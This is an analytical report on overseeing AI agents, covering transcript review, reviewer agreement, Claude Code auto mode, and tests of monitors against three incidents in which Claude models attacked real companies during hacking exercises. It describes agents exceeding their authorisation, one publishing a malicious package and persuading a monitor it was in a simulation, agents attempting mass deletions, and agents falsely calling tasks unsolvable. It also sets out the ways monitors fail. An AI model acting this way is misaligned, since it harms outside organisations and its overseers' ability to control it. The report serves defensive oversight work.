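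Real faults were common in this case. During a freeze of about a month that began in April 2026, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its environments and fixed them before reinstating them. Workload may partly explain why reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags, since by spring Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It hasn't said how many flags reviewers wrongly dismissed, so the case is evidence that reviewers make this mistake, but not of how often.

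Reviewers are in a worse position when incidents are rare, because people who see mostly false alarms tend to start dismissing alerts too quickly, a problem security teams call "alert fatigue". If one flag in 240 were real, a reviewer who dismissed every flag unread would be right 99.6% of the time. One who read 50 flags a week would wait almost five weeks, on average, between real cases. The reviewers in *Counsel* judged only about 12% of the strongest model reader's flags to be unwarranted, so their performance may not carry over to a queue made up almost entirely of false alarms.

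#### Agreement between reviewers

How often two reviewers agree depends heavily on the question they are asked. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety test for agents that operate computers, two reviewers used criteria written for each case and agreed on 210 of 216 transcripts. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of reviewers judged whether an agent had stayed within its authority and safety limits, and agreed on only 128 of 160 runs. If each run had a right answer, at least one reviewer was wrong in each of the 32 disagreements, so at least 10% of the 320 individual judgements were mistaken.

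Deciding when to step in seems harder still. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three people followed the same instructions to mark which of an agent's 56 actions called for an intervention, such as a pause or a request for clarification. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Altogether, 23 actions were flagged by at least one person, but none was flagged by all three.

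High agreement can also be misleading when reviewers flag few transcripts. The annotators in *AgentBoundary* (2026) agreed 98.6% of the time on whether an agent had misused a tool, 91.5% on how risky its tool calls were and 49.6% on how helpful it had been. But two people who each flagged 1% of transcripts at random would still agree on about 98% of them, because both would leave nearly all of them unflagged.

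Some measures correct for this by scoring chance agreement as 0 and perfect agreement as 1. On such measures, Pisupati and colleagues report 0.78 for whether a model reader's criticism was sound, and *CodeTracer* (2026) reports 0.73 for which step caused a coding agent to fail. These are respectable scores for difficult questions, though the 0.78 comes from only 15 transcripts. *CodeTracer*'s authors did the annotation themselves, with one person labelling all the runs of a given task. Developers could also assign reviewers by task, because a reviewer who knows what normal runs of a task look like should spot an abnormal one more easily.

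Disagreement between reviewers also makes monitors harder to evaluate. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, GPT-5.4 agreed with an individual reviewer 78% of the time, almost as often as two reviewers agreed with each other. When both reviewers agreed, GPT-5.4 matched them 85% of the time. A developer that compared the model with a single reviewer would count some of that reviewer's mistakes as the model's.

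#### Checking the reviewers

A developer can measure how often its reviewers recognise incidents by adding constructed ones to their queue without saying which they are. With two a week, or 104 a year, a measured recognition rate of 90% would have a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Having realistic incidents to find might also help reviewers stay alert.

A second review also catches some mistakes. The checking rounds in *TRAIL* led to changes in a little over 5% of the steps. For incidents, a second review is most useful for flags that the first reviewer dismissed. When nearly all flags are false alarms, the dismissed flags make up almost the whole queue, so a developer might recheck only a random sample and the cases with the most serious possible consequences.

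### What people add

People can find out things that are not in the transcript. A model reader could tell that the shop's agent had used an administrator's password, and the manager could then say whether that was acceptable. A reviewer can also ask an engineer whether an odd command was part of a planned test.

People may also be better at noticing when a situation has stopped making sense. To publish its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It tried several ways to get money for a number, and when they failed, it found an email provider that didn't require one. Anthropic thinks these steps would probably have made a human participant realise that this was no longer just a test. A reviewer reading them would have had the same clues, but one of Anthropic's monitors later accepted the model's claim that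 it was in a simulation.

Manual reading can also reveal a problem that staff weren't looking for. In one case Webull reports, Claude agents refused parts of a task at Anthropic, and their operators noticed only when someone reviewed the work by hand three days later. AI models that read transcripts can also help people find unfamiliar cases. CAISI gives its models a list of known ways to cheat on each test, plus an "other" category for anything that doesn't fit. It also requires them to include reasons and the numbers of the relevant messages, so a person can go straight to the evidence.

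Reviewers can correct the monitor's instructions. When Dubois and colleagues checked the model they used to detect refusals, they noticed that some agents gave up on a task and claimed that it was unsolvable or that the test was broken. They added this behaviour to the definition of an indirect refusal and ran the model again. A correction like this affects every transcript the monitor reads afterwards, so an hour spent improving its instructions may prevent more missed incidents than an hour spent reviewing flagged transcripts.

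Finally, someone has to decide how to respond. In July, for example, Anthropic stopped the tests and notified the affected organisations. A model could recommend such steps, but they can interrupt other people's work and create legal obligations, so a person with the authority to take them needs to understand the evidence.

### Tools for reading transcripts

Transluce built its Docent software to speed up analysis of agent transcripts, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens each. A user can ask Docent why an agent keeps failing, search runs by meaning and group similar results. According to Transluce's documentation, it also helps users turn a vague idea such as "cheating" into detailed instructions for a model that reads the transcripts, and records people's labels.

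GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points lower than the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, a page that presents Transluce's research, reports that Docent traced the drop to time-outs. The newer model ran out of time in 49% of its attempts, compared with 29% for the older one. A person reading a few transcripts could easily have missed that difference. Unlike a time-out, unauthorised access often leaves no clear record.

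Inspect Scout, which AISI built with Meridian Labs, runs pattern searches and model readers over thousands of transcripts in parallel. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* still advises people to read at least a few transcripts before designing an automated reader, and to check a sample of its results afterwards. Scout can compare a reader's output with human labels. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, it can also handle runs with several agents and histories that the agent's software has compacted. These last two features matter for incidents like the shop's, where part of the evidence is in a subagent's log.

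Dubois and colleagues used Scout to test their refusal reader on 400 transcripts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.998 out of 1. That is an excellent score, but refusals are relatively objective and so fairly easy to identify. One researcher set all the labels, so the test couldn't show whether other people would have labeled the transcripts the same way.

Counting behaviour across many runs can also change how people interpret a test. In its 6,390 hacking transcripts, AISI found that one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another triggered its provider's misuse detector in 30%. A reader who saw only the success rates might have mistaken these failures for a lack of skill.

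None of these figures measures how much time a tool saves reviewers or whether it helps them catch more incidents. A developer could test both by giving two groups of reviewers the same transcripts, some containing constructed incidents, and letting only one group use the tool.

That test is worth running before relying on a tool's explanations, because they can be wrong even when the tool has found a real error. In *Counsel*, people agreed with the strongest model reader about where an error was 88% of the time, but accepted its reasoning only 65% of the time. So in roughly a quarter of cases, the model found a real error but explained it badly. A reviewer who checked only the stated reason might have dismissed a correct flag.

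Dubois and colleagues recommend that people who label transcripts to validate a reader should not see its output. Reviewers working through a queue of flags can't be fully independent, because they know that something flagged the transcript, but they could still judge the excerpt before opening the explanation. *Annotrace* would suit this approach because it has a model and a person answer the same questions about each step, so a developer can compare their answers.

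### Private and disturbing material

False alarms also intrude on users' privacy. If the 141,006 test runs had been customers' conversations, staff using a monitor with a 1% false positive rate would have opened about 1,410 harmless ones to find six incidents. In Anthropic's review of its contractors' conversations, staff read 62 flagged conversations that had not come from red-teaming and found no clear misuse.

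As part of its security work in 2026, Anthropic cut the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold customer data. This protects customers but leaves fewer people to review transcripts, so the monitor has to produce fewer false alarms.

Dubois and colleagues advise removing personal and sensitive information before analysis. In an incident review, this can also remove evidence. If software deleted every password from the shop's transcript, a reviewer couldn't tell that the agent had logged in with a password its subagent had found. Replacing each password with a consistent label, such as "password 1", would keep that connection visible without revealing the password. The reviewer could request the original text if the label wasn't enough.

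Some transcripts are also unpleasant to read. The instructions for *AgentBoundary* warned annotators about offensive content and reminded them that they could skip or flag an item. Reviewers of real misuse are likely to see worse, because monitors select the most harmful material for them. Warnings based only on the user's request would miss some of the worst answers. Transluce's automated search for unwanted behaviour found models encouraging self-harm in response to ordinary-seeming prompts.

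Letting reviewers skip transcripts works well in a research study, where losing a few does little harm. In a queue of possible incidents, a skipped transcript may be the most serious one, so another reviewer has to read it. A team of two or three people may have no one else available.

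## Blocking during the run or reviewing afterwards

An agent has usually finished acting by the time a person opens its flagged transcript. AISI's agents began targeting real people and organisations on 25 July, but a network alert didn't expose them until the morning of 28 July. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI concluded that live monitoring designed for the exercise could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and is now adding it.

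| | Live blocking | Offline review |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the tool call runs | Minutes to months later |
| Evidence | The record up to the proposed action | The whole run, including results and subagents' logs |
| Price | Standard rates, one check per action | Batch rates, one reading per transcript |
| False alarm | Interrupts useful work | Costs some review time |
| Missed incident | The harm goes ahead | The harm has already happened, and nobody learns of it |

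Live checks slow the agent down. Assuming each check takes one second, checking all 1,881 actions in the Claude Mythos 5 run would have added about half an hour to a run of at least ten hours. That matters little in a long unattended job, but a user waiting for a quick answer would notice a one-second delay at every step.

Offline review can also interrupt work if it finds something serious. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. If a live monitor had stopped the first intrusion, Anthropic might have avoided much of that disruption.

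### Auto mode

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, which suggests many approve out of habit. Auto mode replaces most requests with an automated check. It became the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans in August 2026.

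Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it decides:

1. Tools that only read or search run without a check. So do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo through version control.
2. For most other actions, a model gives a one-token answer, block or allow. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the answer is "block", the model looks at the action again and reasons before it decides.
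4. If it still decides to block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its staff, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised.

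| Stage | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Invented leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-token answer | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, asking an agent to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

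#### The price of a false alarm

If auto mode checked all 200 actions in the example run, with a false positive rate of 0.4%, it would wrongly block at least one action in 55% of harmless runs of that length. This is tolerable because the agent usually tries another way, which takes about one extra turn and costs about 8 cents. If every false alarm ended the run, more than half of these harmless runs would fail.

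Real sessions probably have fewer denials, because many actions skip the check. At Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a denial.

The check is also cheap, because the model receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Suppose each tool call is 100 tokens long, the monitor's instructions are 5,000 tokens, and the second stage writes 300 tokens of reasoning. Checking all 200 actions with Claude Sonnet 5.5 would then cost roughly 45 cents, or 3% of the cost of the run. Anthropic no longer charges users on several plans for these checks.

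#### Compared with people

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. But the decline over a session fits what security teams know about alert fatigue. People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. A developer that wants a person to approve dangerous actions should therefore request approval rarely.

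Auto mode has also prevented damage at Anthropic. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers (isolated units in which programs run) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, whereas an offline monitor could only have explained the loss of the jobs afterwards.

### The monitors on three incidents

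IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that Anthropic said, when it disclosed the incidents in July, that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. In September, Anthropic published a test of that claim. It ran several monitors on transcripts from the three disclosed incidents, leaving out the January run by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

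| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, actions only | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged | Over 40% of turns flagged |
| Auto mode | 66% of actions denied | 7% of actions denied | 55% of actions denied |
| Offline monitor, with chain of thought | About 1% of actions flagged | Flagged after the model stated the harm | About 50% of actions in the attack flagged |
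| Offline monitor, without chain of thought | About 50% flagged | Not flagged | No result reported |

#### Cyber classifiers

The cyber classifiers on Anthropic's public models block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic tested the versions for Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, and all three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens of each transcript, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When run on the actions alone, each classifier flagged more than 40% of turns, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session.

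The classifiers would certainly have prevented these incidents, but they would also have prevented the tests. They flagged many turns before the models had reached the internet, when the hacking was still part of the exercise, so Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking tests. The result is reassuring about the public models, because almost nobody using those needs Claude to break into a computer, but it doesn't help a tester tell an attack on a practice target from an attack on a real company.

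#### Auto mode on the same runs

Auto mode would have denied most of the actions by Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7. In follow-up tests, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a denial and went back to looking around. Mythos 5 often tried a similar action, which auto mode also blocked. Anthropic ran only a few of these tests, but expects that auto mode would have stopped both attacks.

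The software's limits on repeated denials would also have helped. If auto mode denied 55% of Opus 4.7's actions at random, three denials in a row would occur after about 11 actions on average. In the most aggressive run, the attack began at around action 1,816 and the model started downloading users' email addresses at action 1,841. So a user would probably have had a chance to step in before the download, and before the model deleted a user's account at around action 1,911.

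Auto mode would have denied only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because the run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode is instructed to allow. Anthropic thinks this might not have reliably prevented harm. But if that rate held across the whole run of more than 1,200 actions, there would have been over 80 denials, and auto mode stops a run at 20. Evenly spread denials would have reached that limit at about action 290, long before the model turned to neighbouring systems at around action 764. At action 290 the model was still working on its proper task, so the stop would have been a false alarm, even though it would have prevented the later intrusion.

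#### The offline monitor

Anthropic tested part of its offline pipeline: the Opus 4.8 monitor, which reads an agent's writing and its context, and the filter that follows it. The monitor would have caught Opus 4.7 but would probably have missed Mythos 5, because it accepted Mythos 5's claim to be in a simulation.

The monitor caught the research model only because the model wrote in its chain of thought that it had caused harm. Without the chain of thought, the monitor flagged nothing in that run, possibly because the commands and results alone did not make it clear that anyone had been harmed.

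#### How far the test goes

Three incidents are a very small test. A monitor that catches two of the three could have a recall anywhere from 9% to 99%, and one that catches all three could still have a recall as low as 29%. All three happened in one partner's hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence about office work or coding.

The percentages also come from running monitors on transcripts of completed runs. In a live run, the first denial would have changed what the agent did next. All the transcripts contained an incident, so the test doesn't measure how many harmless runs each monitor would have flagged.

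### Why more text did not always help

A monitor that reads more of a transcript has more evidence, but some of that evidence is the agent's own account of what it is doing. This account can reveal an intention that the actions alone would not, as it did for the research model. It can also contain a mistaken or self-serving argument, and a monitor that accepts the argument will judge the actions by it. When the chain of thought was removed, the share of Mythos 5 actions that the monitor flagged rose from about 1% to about 50%.

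Anthropic had already designed auto mode with this in mind. Its classifier receives neither the agent's explanations nor the tool results, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions, perhaps partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read. But the classifier did need the user's messages, because when it received only the tool calls, it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

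Leaving out tool results also removes information the classifier may need. If an agent deletes "job 123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish a number the agent found in a list of the user's jobs from one the agent made up.

Giving the classifier facts that the software can check directly can help, because the classifier then doesn't have to rely on the agent's account. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, spent two weeks looking for attacks that auto mode missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

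For offline review, a developer could have the monitor read each transcript twice, once with the chain of thought and once without, and flag it if either reading raised concerns. This would have caught all three incidents. If reasoning makes up 400 of the 2,000 tokens in each turn of the example run, the second reading would have 320,000 input tokens, which would cost about $1.28 at Fable 5.2's batch price. The second reading would probably add false alarms, though. Anthropic hasn't published how often the monitor flags ordinary traffic when the chain of thought is missing, and in a hacking exercise almost every command looks alarming without an explanation.

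Anthropic plans to make its offline monitoring harder to sway with arguments like Mythos 5's.

### The August 2026 classifier

In August, Anthropic added a live classifier to its testing environments. It looks for models that aggressively probe their environment, try to escape it, or unexpectedly get internet access. When it flags an action, the software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

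This addresses the main weakness of the cyber classifiers, which is that they also flag permitted hacking. Reaching the internet from an environment that should be closed is never part of the task, even if the command used is an ordinary one.

Ending the task is also harsher than auto mode's response, but a test is usually easy to repeat. A false alarm during a test wastes the money spent on the run so far, perhaps $16 for a run like the one in the example. A user whose agent stopped halfway through moving a database would lose far more.

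Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors "reliably" catch the behaviour in the incidents, but gives no percentages or false positive rate. It built the monitors after studying those incidents, so this result is to be expected. A more informative test would use escapes that the designers had not seen.

A model in training learns from whatever affects its score, so a monitor that lowers that score could teach it to avoid detection instead of to behave well. Anthropic says it adapted the classifier for training environments to avoid creating that incentive. Most training had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or an updated classifier.

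Anthropic also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to monitor those models live. Their monitors should cover the model's reasoning, actions and network activity, and have a description of what the exercise allows. If a run goes beyond those limits, the monitor should end it and alert a person. Such a monitor could have compared the real company's address with the permitted targets, without working out what Opus 4.7 believed.

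Telling the agent its limits may help as much as telling the monitor. Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 run, adding different information each time. In the unmodified replays, the model acted against the real company 69% of the time. This fell to 23%, mostly harmless reading, when the company's system displayed a notice that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator prohibited access. Giving a reason when blocking an action might therefore also deter later attempts, at least with a model that respects the reason.

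### When to pay for each

The case for blocking depends mainly on how much of the harm a developer could still undo after a later review. Suppose a run has probability *p* of an incident that would cause harm *H*, and let *d* be the share of the harm that can still be avoided or undone when the offline review finishes. If live blocking and offline review have recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂, the extra harm that blocking prevents per run is

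*pH*(*r*₁ − *dr*₂)

This assumes that blocking an incident prevents all its harm. If live blocking catches 83% of incidents, as auto mode did in its test on overeager actions, and offline review catches an assumed 90%, offline review does better when more than 92% of the harm can be undone. If none of the harm can be undone, offline review prevents none of it in that run, though it may prevent the next incident.

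Blocking also has to save more than it costs. On the assumptions above, auto mode costs about 51 cents per 200-turn run, including the checks and the retries after false alarms. At the rate of irreversible incidents in Anthropic's July review, one in 23,500 runs, blocking would save money if the average incident cost more than about $14,000. At one incident per million runs, the threshold would be about $610,000. If each false alarm ended the run and wasted half its cost on average, the threshold at the higher incident rate would rise to almost $140,000. A developer that can't keep the cost of false alarms low should therefore block only the most dangerous actions.

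| What the agent can do | Protection |
|---|---|
| Read and edit files in a project with version history | Later review |
| Change shared systems that have tested backups | Later review before the backups expire, with blocking for mass changes |
| Publish software, change access rights or start cloud machines | Blocking, plus review within minutes |
| Send confidential data out, make payments or delete data without a backup | Blocking, plus later review, with a person approving the largest actions |

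Reading files belongs in the first row only when the agent is allowed to access them. Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data, and restoring a backup could not undo that. Publishing can be equally hard to undo: outside systems installed Mythos 5's malicious package before the registry removed it.

Some harm is irreversible only because of how a developer has set up its systems. Keeping deleted files for 30 days, or holding outgoing messages for ten minutes, leaves time to review the transcript before the harm becomes permanent. Storage is cheap, so this will often cost less than a better monitor.

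A developer can also save its most careful review for just before an irreversible action. Fable 5.2 could read up to 400,000 tokens of history at the standard price for $3.20, so two such reviews in a run would cost at most $6.40 in input, about half the price of checking every action with the same model. The agent would wait longer for each review, but would only have to wait twice. Software would have to recognise irreversible actions in advance, which is fairly easy for payments but harder for a script that deletes files among many other steps.

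Most developers whose agents can do irreversible things should both block actions during the run and review transcripts afterwards. Auto mode missed about one in six overeager actions, and someone has to find those later. Its denials can also help reviewers decide what to read, since a run with several denials deserves a closer look than one with none. Anthropic considers blocking actions and reading the chain of thought complementary, because either the action or the reasoning can look innocent when the other is dangerous.

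Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for important changes to live systems. Its study suggests that this works only if requests for those changes don't come after 50 routine ones.
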